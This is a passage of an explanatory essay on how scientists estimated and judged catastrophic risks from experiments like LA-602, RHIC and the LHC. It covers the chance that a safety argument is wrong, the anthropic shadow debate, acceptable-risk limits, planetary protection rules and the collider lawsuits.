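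Accounts written for the fiftieth anniversary in 2025 pay more attention to the people and politics involved. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) opens with Berg, who did not want to say whether he regretted raising the alarm, given the public outcry and threats of regulation that followed. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* traces the debate back to a 1971 summer school in Sicily, where about eighty scientists discussed the hazards and prospects of genetic engineering over beer until midnight. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* describes how the press was already debating the engineering of human beings in the early 1970s. The organisers of Asilomar had kept both that subject and biological weapons off the agenda, so the safety record of K-12 is not evidence about either.

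Walters thinks the worst fault of the 1976 rules may have been the lack of a clear procedure for changing them, which made any proposal to relax them look like a breach. By early 1979 even Singer, one of the first to urge caution, was complaining that NIH was too slow. The 1978 revision had just introduced a procedure in which anyone could propose a change, NIH published it for comment, and the committee debated it in public. Over the next few years NIH amended the rules about every three months, usually to loosen them.

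## The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Most of the safety arguments described so far contained mistakes, such as the tenfold error in Brookhaven's first lunar bounds and the reaction that LA-602 left out. None led to a disaster, but anyone who reads that a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance should also ask how likely the reasoning behind that number is to be wrong.

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) shows how to account for the chance that a safety argument is wrong when estimating the probability of a disaster.

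### From one in a billion to one in a million

Let X be the disaster, and let A be the statement that the safety argument is sound. When scientists calculate a probability, they calculate P(X|A), the probability of the disaster given that their argument is sound. They cannot allow for a mistake they don't know they have made. A reader who wants the overall probability needs two more quantities:

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|¬A) P(¬A)

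P(¬A) is the chance that the argument is unsound, and P(X|¬A) is the chance of disaster if it is.

Ord and colleagues take a report that puts the probability at one in a billion. Suppose the argument looks very solid, and a reader gives it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsound. Suppose the reader also thinks disaster unlikely even then, again 1 in 1,000. The probability is

P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

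The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so if the disaster did happen, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 that the argument had been wrong.

Making the calculation more precise hardly helps. Bethe's "simply impossible" amounts to P(X|A) = 0, and a reader with the same doubts about the argument would still arrive at a probability of one in a million. Mangano said in a talk about the LHC that if the collider's black holes were dangerous, a particular white dwarf would have had less than a 10⁻⁴⁰ chance of surviving. The legal scholar Johnson (2017) objects in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* that a number this small means very little, because a mistake somewhere in the derivation is so much more likely.

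The formula matters much less for ordinary risks. If the report had put the probability at 10%, the same doubts would change it to 9.99%.

### How often scientific work contains mistakes

Nobody has counted the errors in safety arguments, so Ord and colleagues collected error rates from other kinds of work.

| Kind of work | Share with a mistake |
|---|---|
| Biomedical papers that journals retracted | 0.006% |
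| Estimated retractions if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones | 0.1% to 1% |
| Drug doses in hospitals | 1% to 2% |
| Statistical results in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* | about 11% |
| Spreadsheets in everyday use | about 88% |

None of these is a close match for a safety report. Retractions exclude unnoticed flaws, and some result from fraud. Most of the faulty statistics were rounding or copying errors, which rarely overturn a conclusion. Physicists writing a safety report are probably better at arithmetic than hospital staff and have more time to check it, but Ord and colleagues doubt that the physicists are many orders of magnitude more reliable, and suggest a rate of about one mistake in 1,000 simple calculations.

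(The figures are easy to garble, too. Johnson turns the 11% of statistical *results* into one in ten *articles*. Since an article usually reports several results, the share of articles with at least one mistake should be higher.)

Longer arguments have more steps that could be wrong. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the supernova argument for RHIC. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁴)³⁰, or about 0.3%. That is 1.5 million times the bound the argument was meant to establish, 2 in a billion per year of running the collider.

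### Errors of theory, model and calculation

A single figure for P(¬A) gives a reviewer no idea where to look. Ord and colleagues therefore divide a safety argument into a theory, a model and a calculation. To find out whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, for example, an astronomer starts from a theory of gravity. The model specifies which bodies to include and where they are, and the calculation works out their paths. The argument is sound only if the theory (T) and the model (M) are both good enough for the purpose and the calculation (C) is correct:

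P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

The first safety argument about black holes at colliders took the ordinary theory of gravity for granted. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole, because gravity is far too weak at such small distances. Two years later, as Johnson recounts, two teams of theorists showed that the LHC might be able to make them if space has extra dimensions. Extra dimensions remain hypothetical, but because they might exist, the 1999 argument no longer settled the matter.

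The standard example of a model error is Castle Bravo, the hydrogen bomb that the United States exploded at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954. Its designers at Los Alamos predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. The fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers expected lithium-6 to contribute to the explosion and treated lithium-7 as inert. But the lithium-7 turned much faster than expected into tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily (Nielsen 2026, *Which Future?*). Fallout spread over parts of the Marshall Islands and onto a Japanese fishing boat, where one man received a fatal dose of radiation.

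Castle Bravo's designers knew the general physics well, but their list of reactions was too short. LA-602, written at the same laboratory eight years earlier, had relied on the same kind of list. Castle Bravo released about two and a half times its expected yield, which Nielsen gives as 6 megatons. An error of that size would not have changed LA-602's conclusion at the temperature of a real bomb, where the margin was enormous. It would have reversed the result for air at 10 MeV, where losses exceeded gains by a factor of only 1.6.

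An error as small as a wrong sign can break an argument. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from one of its internal models, which reported progress on 372 unsolved mathematics problems. Less than a day later the company withdrew three of them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI explained that a sign error had broken an argument in one manuscript and that the other two depended on the same construction, according to the Chinese news site 金融界 in *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文* (2026). The company also revised 14 others to repair proofs, correct statements or clarify assumptions.

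Three in 722 is about 0.4%, which is low for research on open problems and within the range that Ord and colleagues estimated for retractions. This rate includes only the mistakes that were found in one day.

Mathematicians can now remove most errors of this kind with a proof checker such as Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions and assumptions. But some errors can still pass. *OpenAI retire 3 manuscrits de maths produits par IA* (2026), from the French news site Actu Alt Plus, discusses this limitation. Lean does not test whether the assumptions describe the world. A perfect checker would have accepted the Castle Bravo designers' calculation of a yield of about 6 megatons, because it followed from their false assumption that lithium-7 was inert. Machine-checked proof can bring P(C) very close to 1, but it does not change P(T) or P(M|T).

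### What a second argument adds

No argument can rule out its own failure, but a second argument can reduce the risk this leaves. Suppose another team reaches the same estimate of one in a billion by a different route, and its argument also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsound. If the two arguments fail independently, the chance that both are unsound is one in a million. If the chance of disaster in that case is still 1 in 1,000, the second term of the formula falls to one in a billion. Adding the one in a billion that remains when an argument holds gives a total of about 2 in a billion, which is 500 times lower than the risk with the first argument alone.

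Suppose the two arguments share something, such as a measurement or an assumption about strange matter, so that if the first is unsound, there is a 1 in 10 chance that the second is too. The chance that both are unsound is then 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in a million.

| Arguments | Chance that all are unsound | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Two, independent | 1 in 1 million | 2 in 1 billion |
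| Two, with a 10% chance that the second fails if the first does | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Two, with a 50% chance that the second fails if the first does | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2 million |

In the third row, the second argument cuts the risk only tenfold, and most of the gain is lost, even though the correlation between the two failures is only about 0.1. Further arguments that depend on the same assumption would not help much. If that assumption has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the risk stays at about 1 in 10 million however many arguments rely on it.

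The table also uses the same chance of disaster, 1 in 1,000, whether one argument has failed or two. The chance may be higher if both have failed, since that would suggest that scientists understand the subject less well than they thought.

Shared mistakes are common in practice. One wrong sign invalidated three of OpenAI's manuscripts. Johnson describes a similar case at the LHC, where a magnet unit exploded during a test in 2007. The director of Fermilab, the American laboratory that built the unit, wrote that his staff were "dumbfounded that we missed some very simple balance of forces". Four engineering reviews between 1998 and 2002 had also missed the fault. If each review had an independent 1 in 10 chance of missing it, the chance of all four doing so would have been 1 in 10,000. More likely, the reviewers all made the same mistaken assumption.

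People who want the same answer can also make the same mistakes. All five members of the group that reviewed the LHC's safety in 2008 came from CERN's theory division. One of them, John Ellis, later called such reviews "a foregone conclusion". He meant that the cosmic-ray argument always ruled out the danger in the end, but his remark gives little reason to think that anyone looked very hard for a flaw. Johnson notes that outsiders would be hard to find, since about half the world's particle physicists do research at CERN and most of the others know them.

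Ord and colleagues recommend that other people repeat the calculations independently, and that a "red team" try to show that the danger is real while a "blue team" tries to assess it objectively. Kent had done the red team's job for RHIC without being asked. Ord and colleagues think such methods could often reduce the chance of error by several orders of magnitude. Judging by the figures above, that seems possible only if the teams reason differently.

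Giddings and Mangano's three arguments about black holes show how arguments can be chosen to support one another. If the first, that black holes evaporate, failed because physicists were wrong about the quantum process involved, black holes would probably keep their electric charge too. That would make the second argument, which covers charged black holes, more likely to hold. The third, from the ages of white dwarfs, relies mostly on astronomy. Ord and colleagues praise this structure, but the same two people worked out all three arguments in one paper, so a shared habit of thought could still affect all of them.

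### A flaw that went unnoticed for five years

In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, published about five years after RHIC began running, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) objected to the way physicists had used the Earth's survival as evidence. They pointed to an observer selection effect, the bias that arises because only survivors can examine the record. If vacuum decay destroyed the average region of space every 10,000 years, anyone alive would still find that their own region had been spared. Tegmark and Bostrom concluded that our survival so far does not show that such disasters are rare.

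The problem is worst for vacuum decay, because the first sign of a decay elsewhere would reach us at the moment it destroyed us. If strangelets made a distant star explode, astronomers could see the explosion and survive.

Tegmark and Bostrom looked for evidence that this bias would not affect, and chose the date when the Earth formed. Other astronomers had already estimated f(t), the rate at which habitable planets formed at a time t after the Big Bang. If catastrophes strike at random, with an average interval of τ (the Greek letter tau), a place has a probability of e^(−t/τ) of escaping them for a time t. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore took the formation dates that observers find for their own planets to follow

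f*(t) ∝ f(t) × e^(−t/τ)

If τ, the average interval between catastrophes, is short, the exponential factor removes nearly all the late planets, and almost every observer lives on an early one. But the Earth formed late, 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. This rules out an average interval below 2.5 billion years with 95% confidence, and one below 1.1 billion years with 99.9% confidence. Tegmark and Bostrom rounded the second figure to at most one catastrophe per billion years, or a probability of 10⁻⁹ a year. According to the Brookhaven report, nature would trigger such disasters at least 1,000 times as often as an accelerator, so they divided by 1,000 to get an upper bound of 10⁻¹² a year on the risk from accelerators.

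Kent soon corrected this correction. *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* points out that a planet can be destroyed only after it exists. Suppose observers take 4.6 billion years to evolve. Any planet, whether it formed early or late, must then survive that long to have observers, and its chance of doing so is e^(−4.6/τ), with τ in billions of years. Frequent catastrophes therefore don't make observers more likely to live on early planets, and the Earth's age can't be used to estimate how frequent catastrophes are.

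The factor e^(−t/τ) is right only if a catastrophe can also stop a planet from forming later in the same place. A passing strangelet or black hole would not do that. (Kent's note prints the exponent upside down, as −τ/t, which does not affect the point.)

Vacuum decay would prevent planets from forming, so the bound still holds for that hazard despite Kent's objection. Tegmark and Bostrom had partly foreseen the difficulty. For strangelets and black holes, they claimed the bound only if a destroyed planet would destroy its neighbours. Otherwise, they relied on the fact that the other planets of the solar system still exist.

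Kent's second criticism was that the factor of 1,000 could be too high. On the Brookhaven report's most conservative assumptions, natural collisions would cause disasters only about ten times as often as an accelerator would, which would raise the bound to 10⁻¹⁰ a year. To keep the bound at 10⁻¹², someone would have to show that the probability of those assumptions being true is small compared with 10⁻¹², and nobody had. Kent also denied that 10⁻¹² a year would be "reassuringly small", but that depends on what risk is acceptable.

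In 2008, Ord and colleagues used this episode as their example of a flaw in an important safety argument. They wrote that Tegmark and Bostrom had found and fixed the flaw. They warned that the correction might itself be flawed, but did not mention Kent's reply.

### The anthropic shadow and its critics

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) later extended the idea to natural disasters of all kinds. It argues that people who estimate risks from the historical record will systematically underestimate the ones that could have wiped them out.

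They imagine a supervolcano with an even chance of erupting in any million years, and suppose that humanity survives one eruption in ten. Of all the histories that leave somebody alive at the end of the period, the fraction that include an eruption is

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 1/11

The real probability, one half, is 5.5 times as large. This factor is larger for deadlier events and becomes infinite for an event that nobody could survive. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we can't use history at all to judge how likely such events are. They say that Hut and Rees, and also the LHC's safety group, overlooked this.

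*A Pin and a Balloon* (Turchin, 2022) builds on this idea, suggesting that we probably live in a world where some sterilising catastrophe is long overdue, so a surprisingly small human action might set it off.

Critics think the effect is an illusion. An online forum post, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, disputed it, though with extreme uncertainty. The philosopher Thomas (2024) gives the fullest reply in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. Thomas accepts the arithmetic of Ćirković and colleagues but thinks they address the wrong question. They start from a known probability and work out what survivors would see, whereas someone assessing a risk knows what survivors have seen and wants to find the probability.

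An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose humanity has survived 22 periods of a million years each and finds traces of two eruptions, one for every 11 periods. Suppose also that the chance of an eruption in each period is either 1/2 or 1/11. Among survivors, two eruptions are about 15 times as likely if the chance is 1/2, because survivors of such a dangerous world will have seen unusually few. But the probability of surviving all 22 periods is about 1 in 500,000 if the chance is 1/2 and about 15% if it is 1/11, so survival favours 1/11 by about 79,000 to 1. Taken together, the two ratios favour 1/11 by about 5,000 to 1, so the observed frequency is a good guide in this example.

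Thomas also imagines a Martian who would exist whatever happened on Earth. The Martian studies the Earth's record, sees no fatal eruptions over a very long time, and reasonably concludes that they are rare. Thomas argues that people on Earth, who have the same record, should draw the same conclusion, even though they could never have seen a record that included a fatal eruption.

The arithmetic is persuasive, but the argument depends on how people should treat their own existence as evidence, which philosophers disagree about. Thomas expects controversy over the premise that people should match their degrees of belief to known chances even when those chances affect how many people will ever exist.

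If Thomas is right, Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for a problem that did not exist. Thomas recalculates their bound on vacuum decay directly from the fact that our region has lasted 13.7 billion years. At 95% confidence, the average interval between decays must then be at least 4.5 billion years, which is a stronger bound than the 2.5 billion years Tegmark and Bostrom got from the Earth's formation date.

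Careful people have argued for a long time over a single step of the cosmic-ray argument. Ord and colleagues took the episode as evidence that P(¬A) is not tiny even for an important argument in physics. The later dispute does not weaken that case, since at least one of the parties must be wrong and nobody knows for certain which.

### Does the method prove too much?

A natural objection to the formula is that if an argument is unsound, the true probability could also be lower than the one it gave. Ord and colleagues agree that this is so in general, but a probability of one in a billion can rise much further than it can fall. For the same reason, doubts about an argument that disaster is nearly certain should lower the probability.

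Others worry that the method would rule out every action, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that if there is no plausible mechanism for such a disaster, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to cause it, so the two risks cancel.

Physicists at CERN used a similar comparison to dismiss fears about the LHC. The theorist Nima Arkani-Hamed joked that quantum mechanics gives the collider a minuscule chance of making dragons that might eat us. Johnson replies that this is a straw man, because nobody had worried about dragons and the same remark applies to every activity. The LHC's critics had pointed to a particular mechanism, published by theorists, through which the collider might do something that a pencil could not. An assessor can therefore ignore bare possibilities, but has to consider that a safety argument may be wrong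 when it was supposed to rule out a specific danger.

The method also applies to itself, since Ord and colleagues may have made a mistake too. They work out what follows if there is a 90% chance that they have, and that readers should simply accept the reported one in a billion. The remaining 10% still gives weight to one in a million, so the average is

(0.9 × 10⁻⁹) + (0.1 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 10⁻⁷

A reader who mostly disbelieves them should still raise the reported figure a hundredfold.

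The charge that P(X|¬A) is a guess is harder to answer, because the probability of disaster is nearly proportional to it. In the original example, changing P(X|¬A) from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 raises the probability of disaster to 1 in 10,000, while changing it to 1 in a million lowers the probability to 2 in a billion. Ord and colleagues conceded that we have very little idea what value to use, but for the LHC they put the burden of justifying a low value on those defending the collider's safety. If people would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being unsound, P(X|¬A) would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had made a case for so low a figure.

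Johnson bounds the risk using only the chance that the safety argument is wrong, which avoids having to guess how likely a disaster would be if it were. From the error rates of other scientific work, Johnson gives the LHC's safety assessment roughly a 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 chance of being wrong, and treats this as most of the upper bound on the risk. The bound is valid if the error rates are right, because it assumes that a flawed assessment would make disaster certain, but it is nearly useless as an estimate. Johnson acknowledges that a flawed assessment would not mean that the machine was dangerous.

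An assessor can improve the estimate somewhat by asking how likely a disaster would be if the safety argument were wrong. Without the evidence from the Moon and the stars, a dangerous strangelet at RHIC would still have to meet the four theoretical conditions that Busza and colleagues listed. A reader who gave each condition a 1 in 10 chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would put the probability of all four at 1 in 10,000. These numbers are guesses too, but a critic can dispute them one at a time.

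P(X|¬A) also depends on how the argument failed. An arithmetical error in the astronomy would leave the theoretical reasons as strong as before, but a misunderstanding of strange matter itself might undermine some of them too. It would therefore be better to estimate P(X|¬A) separately for errors of theory, model and calculation than to give a single figure.

Some errors do not make disaster any likelier. LA-602 overstated how readily nitrogen nuclei react, so correcting the error made ignition of the atmosphere look less likely. Even the dispute over observer selection matters little for vacuum decay at RHIC. Hut and Rees estimated that about 10⁴⁷ natural collisions have occurred over the history of the universe, or very roughly 10⁴⁶ in a billion years. If Tegmark and Bostrom are right that these collisions could have caused at most one catastrophe per billion years, the chance per collision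 is at most 10⁻⁴⁶, and the bound for RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions is about 2 × 10⁻³⁵. That is ten times the original bound but still extremely small. Error rates such as those for retractions include every serious mistake, even those that exaggerate the danger. For this reason, they overstate the chance of a mistake that hides a danger.

When a hazard's frequency can be estimated, a safety argument can fail completely and leave the probability much as it was. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate of about one in a billion a year for a large asteroid impact. If an astronomer's proof that no such asteroid will arrive next year turned out to be wrong, we would return to that estimate, because it does not depend on the proof. Similarly, a lottery player who miscalculates the odds can look up how many tickets have won. An unprecedented hazard has no such frequency, so P(X|¬A) has to be estimated from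 any other reasons to think the disaster unlikely.

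## How improbable is improbable enough, and who decides

Even if everyone agreed on the probability of a disaster, after allowing for mistakes in the argument, somebody would have to decide whether it was low enough to go ahead. Kent complained in 2003 that nobody seemed to have examined this question seriously. The physicists who assessed RHIC had derived bounds on the risk but had no agreed limit to compare them with.

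### What 120 expected deaths means

Kent argued that the bound Dar and colleagues derived from exploding stars, 2 in 100 million, was not enough to justify running RHIC. The argument has three premises:

1. A bound is reassuring by itself only if we would go ahead knowing that the true risk was equal to it.
2. A probability p of killing N people is at least as bad as killing pN people for certain.
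3. No government would have let RHIC run if it had been certain to kill 120 people.

A risk equal to the bound means 120 expected deaths. By the second premise, this is at least as bad as 120 certain deaths, which the third premise rules out. The bound therefore fails the test in the first premise. Kent left open whether the theoretical arguments against strangelets were good enough without the bound.

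The second premise combines two principles of risk analysis. One is that sensible people are averse to risk, which is why they buy insurance even though insurers profit on average. The other is that harm rises at least in proportion to the number of deaths, so killing a thousand people is at least a thousand times as bad as killing one. The third premise is a guess about politics, but few would dispute it. Kent thought most people would accept no more than ten certain deaths.

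Álvaro De Rújula, one of the physicists who had derived the bound, led CERN's panel on the question. According to Kent, he told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. His reaction is understandable, because RHIC could not kill exactly 120 people, and a 2 in 100 million chance of dying is about a typical American's chance of being killed by a shark in a given year. But a machine that imposed this risk on every person separately would kill about 120 people, and the small risk to each would not excuse those deaths. De Rújula's objection would have been stronger against someone who presented 120 as a forecast instead of an upper bound.

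### A limit taken from radiation rules

Kent also looked for a limit in existing policy. Britain's National Radiological Protection Board required the operators of nuclear waste sites to keep reducing the risk of serious harm until it was below one in a million a year. The figure applied to the people most exposed, usually between a few and a few hundred, and the accidents in question would typically kill fewer than ten. Kent concluded that British policy did not accept a risk above one in a million a year of killing about five people. The same number of expected deaths, spread over the whole population, gives

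(10⁻⁶ × 5) / (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ a year

An acceptable risk of destroying the Earth would have to be well below this.

The step from five people to everyone is open to question. A rule that protects the most exposed person can also be read as a limit on each individual's risk, and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the Earth would put each individual exactly at that limit. Read this way, the rule would allow a risk a billion times higher than Kent's limit, or 6,000 expected deaths a year. Hardly anyone would accept that either, so a rule written for small groups is probably a poor guide to risks that everyone shares.

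Kent's stricter limit counts people who have not been born. Suppose that humanity could last for the billion years the Earth has left, with about 10 billion people alive at any time and each living for a century. Destroying the Earth now would then cost

10¹⁰ × (10⁹ / 10²) = 10¹⁷ lives

This is about ten million times today's population, so the limit falls to 10⁻²² a year. Kent admitted that the calculation was crude and that it is hard to say who bears the loss if future people never exist. Readers can test whether they share the intuition behind the calculation by asking whether killing everyone would be *far* worse than killing almost everyone, given that the two cases differ very little in immediate deaths.

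### Benefits, progress and asteroids

Kent's critics objected that these limits ignore the benefits of research. Kent thought this partly fair. A discovery at RHIC might one day save many lives, and the chance of that is not obviously small compared with 10⁻¹⁵. But the comparison with 120 certain deaths already allows for benefits, since people would not accept those deaths even for good physics. Anyone who appeals to benefits also concedes that the risk is not negligible, and would have to show that it was worth taking. Nobody had done that for RHIC.

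Others said that such strict limits would halt science. Kent replied that nobody had tried very hard to meet them. At RHIC, more theoretical work and some cautious preliminary experiments could almost certainly have tightened the bounds a great deal. But the objection is stronger once we allow for the chance that a safety argument is wrong. If an argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsound, the total risk stays below 10⁻¹⁵ a year only if the chance of disaster, given that the argument is unsound, is below one in a trillion a year. It is hard to imagine anyone showing that for a new kind of hazard.

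A third group compared the risk with natural ones. An asteroid 10 kilometres wide hits the Earth about once in 100 million years and might wipe out humanity, which puts the natural risk of extinction from asteroids at roughly 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ a year. Some people involved in policy at CERN and Brookhaven suggested that an artificial risk smaller than this would be acceptable. Kent answered that although everyone now alive will probably die within 120 years, this would not excuse an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year. Asteroid impacts may also be partly avoidable, since people are working on ways to deflect asteroids.

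The choice of test matters a lot. The table compares two of the RHIC bounds, divided by ten to give a risk per year, with the limits Kent discussed.

| Test | Limit per year | Supernova bound (2 × 10⁻⁹) | Most favourable lunar bound (2 × 10⁻¹²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller than the asteroid risk | 10⁻⁹ | 2 times too high | passes |
| Less than one expected death in ten years | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 120 times too high | passes |
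| Radiation rules | 10⁻¹⁵ | 2 million times too high | 2,000 times too high |
| Radiation rules, with future lives | 10⁻²² | 20 trillion times too high | 20 billion times too high |

The bound on vacuum decay passes every test in the table. Even if only gold collisions count, it is about 2 × 10⁻²⁷ a year.

### "A comfortable margin of error"

Brookhaven's committee had started from a much looser standard. In the first version of their report, in October 1999, Busza and colleagues used the Moon's survival to derive upper bounds on the risk. They wrote that two of the weaker bounds, 1 in 10,000 and 2 in 100,000, still left "a comfortable margin of error". A risk of 1 in 10,000 comes to 600,000 expected deaths.

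The committee also described the supernova result as 100 million times below the value required for RHIC's safety. A bound 100 million times weaker would have allowed two expected catastrophes in ten years, so the committee was in effect measuring its margin from a level of risk at which the Earth's destruction was almost certain.

After Kent criticised these remarks, the committee removed them. In the revised report, it did not try to decide what upper limit would be acceptable, or to weigh the probability of a disaster against its severity. This was a reasonable correction for four physicists to make, but it left nobody in particular responsible for the decision. Kent understood that the US government had authorised RHIC partly on the basis of the first version, and knew of no effort by Brookhaven to seek approval again. In April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to the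 uncorrected report.

### Compton's threshold

Compton seems to have had a limit in mind, the three in a million that Pearl Buck reported. Kent thinks Compton probably gave that figure, because he never disowned her article. Bethe suggested to Kent in 2000, through an intermediary, that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head".

With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million risk of ignition meant about 7,000 expected deaths. The Second World War killed more than 20,000 people a day on average, so by this reckoning a bomb that shortened it by one day would have offset the risk. If future people count, the expected loss is three in a million of Kent's 10¹⁷ lives, or 300 billion, and shortening the war by a day would not have come close to offsetting it.

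In Buck's account, the calculated risk fell just under this limit. The two numbers are so close that a reader cannot tell which came first.

### Limits set before the mission

Kent wanted people to agree on acceptable limits before anyone proposed a particular experiment. Space scientists have done this since the 1960s for a different hazard, the contamination of other worlds with microbes from Earth. Scientists might mistake such microbes for native organisms, which could ruin the search for life there. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires states to avoid harmful contamination, and the international Committee on Space Research (COSPAR) maintains voluntary rules for this.

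COSPAR adopted a limit of 1 in 10,000 in 1964. In 2000 an American panel recommended that each mission have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever putting a single living microbe into the ocean that probably lies under the ice of Europa, a moon of Jupiter. Brookhaven's committee had used the same number the year before, as a comfortable upper bound on the chance of destroying the Earth.

To show that a mission met the limit, planners used a method that Carl Sagan and Sidney Coleman published in 1965. They multiplied the number of microbes on the spacecraft at launch by a series of factors, such as the fraction that would survive cleaning, the fraction that would survive radiation in space, and the chance of reaching a habitable place.

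A committee of the US National Academies advised against this method in 2012 because planners often had only a rough idea of the factors, and the factors were often not independent. In a hypothetical case, a spacecraft carries 1,000 microbes and each of seven factors is 1 in 10, so the expected number that reach the ocean is 10³ × 10⁻⁷, or exactly 1 in 10,000. If every factor is really 2 in 10, the result is 128 times higher, or about 1.3%. Dependence between factors can cause a similarly large error. Microbes tough enough to survive the radiation may also be the ones that survive cold and drying, and if they are certain to pass those two steps, the risk rises a hundredfold.

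The committee wanted planners to multiply probabilities only if they could show that the factors were independent and knew their values and variation. Otherwise they should ask seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the destination lacks liquid water or an element that life needs. If any answer gave a clear reason why Earth life could not take hold, the mission would need no further precautions. If none did, engineers would have to heat the whole spacecraft to more than 110°C for 30 hours. Somebody would still have to calculate a probability, because one of the seven questions is whether the spacecraft's chance of reaching a habitable environment within 1,000 years is below 1 in 10,000.

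The latest international policy (COSPAR, 2026) still requires most missions to icy worlds to calculate the probability of contamination. They must show that the chance of introducing a living microbe into any environment warmer than −28°C is below 1 in 10,000 over 1,000 years. No known organism from Earth can multiply below that temperature. The analysis must cover the number of microbes at launch and their survival at each later stage, with conservative estimates for whatever is poorly known. NASA has its own contamination requirement, and *Europa Clipper Planetary Protection Probabilistic Risk Assessment Summary* (Cowing, 2024) describes an assessment of this kind for a spacecraft bound for Jupiter.

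For Mars, scientists translated the probability into a limit on bacterial spores, which engineers can count. An ordinary lander may carry at most 500,000 spores, with an average of no more than 300 per square metre of its surface. COSPAR explains that these limits grew out of attempts to achieve a probability of 1 in 10,000. Engineers can check the spore count with a swab and a culture dish, but whether meeting the limit achieves that probability still depends on the old estimates.

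COSPAR also defines its verbal categories by conditions, while engineers' risk matrices define theirs by frequencies. A "remote" chance of contamination means the target has no environment where Earth organisms could survive and multiply, or that they are very unlikely to reach one. Two assessors who disagree about the category can therefore argue about whether such an environment exists.

COSPAR's limit of 1 in 10,000 may have been arbitrary, since the National Academies found no record of why COSPAR adopted it. But the limit dates from 1964, so it cannot have been chosen to suit a mission proposed for launch in 2024.

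### Who judged

In each historical case, people close to the work decided the risk was acceptable. At Los Alamos, the assessors were also building the bomb, and secrecy kept outsiders from checking their calculations. At Brookhaven, the laboratory's director chose the four reviewers, who came from universities and research institutes, and asked them to gather the arguments about each disaster scenario into a single report.

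CERN drew its 2008 safety group from its own theory division, although one of the five members, Igor Tkachev, had his permanent post at an institute in Moscow. Another member, Mangano, was relying on a paper he had written with Giddings. Giddings was not on the staff, but Johnson notes that CERN had already approved him for a visiting position.

The biologists had just as strong an interest in their own research, but they began by stopping some of it. Over time they also let more outsiders into the decisions, from the citizens' board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to the public procedure for changing the NIH rules in 1978. The collider physicists had to choose between starting a finished machine and leaving it idle, which made compromise harder.

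All these scientists would have died with everyone else if they had been wrong, but that is less of a safeguard than it seems. A physicist who believed that RHIC's true risk was 2 in 100 million would face a tiny chance of dying in return for years of valuable research. The other 6 billion people would face the same chance and get much less for it. A risk can be worth taking for each person who approves it even when the expected deaths among everyone else are unacceptable.

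Closeness to the project also affected how people described the risk. Giddings and Mangano wrote that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever" from black holes. The safety group changed this to "no conceivable danger", and CERN's Scientific Policy Committee then called the group's report "proof" of safety. The wording became more certain at each step, although the later bodies relied on the same analysis. CERN's chief scientific officer, Jos Engelen, told *The New Yorker* in 2007 that officials had instructions to say the probability was zero rather than very small.

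After the arguments over RHIC's bounds, CERN's physicists mostly avoided probabilities. In 2008 Ellis told colleagues about an estimate, attributed to the astronomer Martin Rees, that the LHC's risk was no more than one in 50 million. Ellis had obtained a statement from Rees saying that he had never made an estimate and did not believe there was any risk. One in 50 million equals Dar and colleagues' bound for RHIC, 2 in 100 million, so the figure was probably their bound applied to the LHC.

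### The colliders in court

Opponents of the LHC also went to court. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) follows their lawsuits up to November 2009, when no judge had yet ruled on whether the machine was dangerous. A Swiss court dismissed one suit because a treaty gives CERN immunity there. In Germany, plaintiffs failed to make their government use its CERN membership to prevent full-power operation, and appealed to the Constitutional Court. The European Court of Human Rights rejected a request for emergency measures in a short e-mail that gave no reasons.

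Walter Wagner, who had earlier criticised RHIC, and Luis Sancho asked a federal court in Hawaii to require an environmental impact statement from the US government, which was helping to pay for the LHC. Judge Helen Gillmor found that the law they relied on did not apply because the American role was too small, but she wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists".

A judge with power over CERN would still have had trouble deciding the case. Courts can forbid an activity because it might kill people, but they seldom do. Johnson's best precedent comes from 1946, when a railway in Kentucky feared that a coal mine would cause landslides onto its track. The lower court refused to intervene because a slide would hit a train only by an unlikely coincidence. The appeals court reversed, declaring that "a court of equity will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds",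 a rule that would forbid almost everything if taken literally.

American courts often decide whether to halt an activity before trial by comparing the hardship on each side. If the plaintiffs would suffer far more, they need only raise serious questions. The loss of the Earth outweighs any delay to physics, so the case depends on whether the question is serious. A judge might have to decide that within days, from a paper that Ellis seemed to think even physicists from other fields might not understand.

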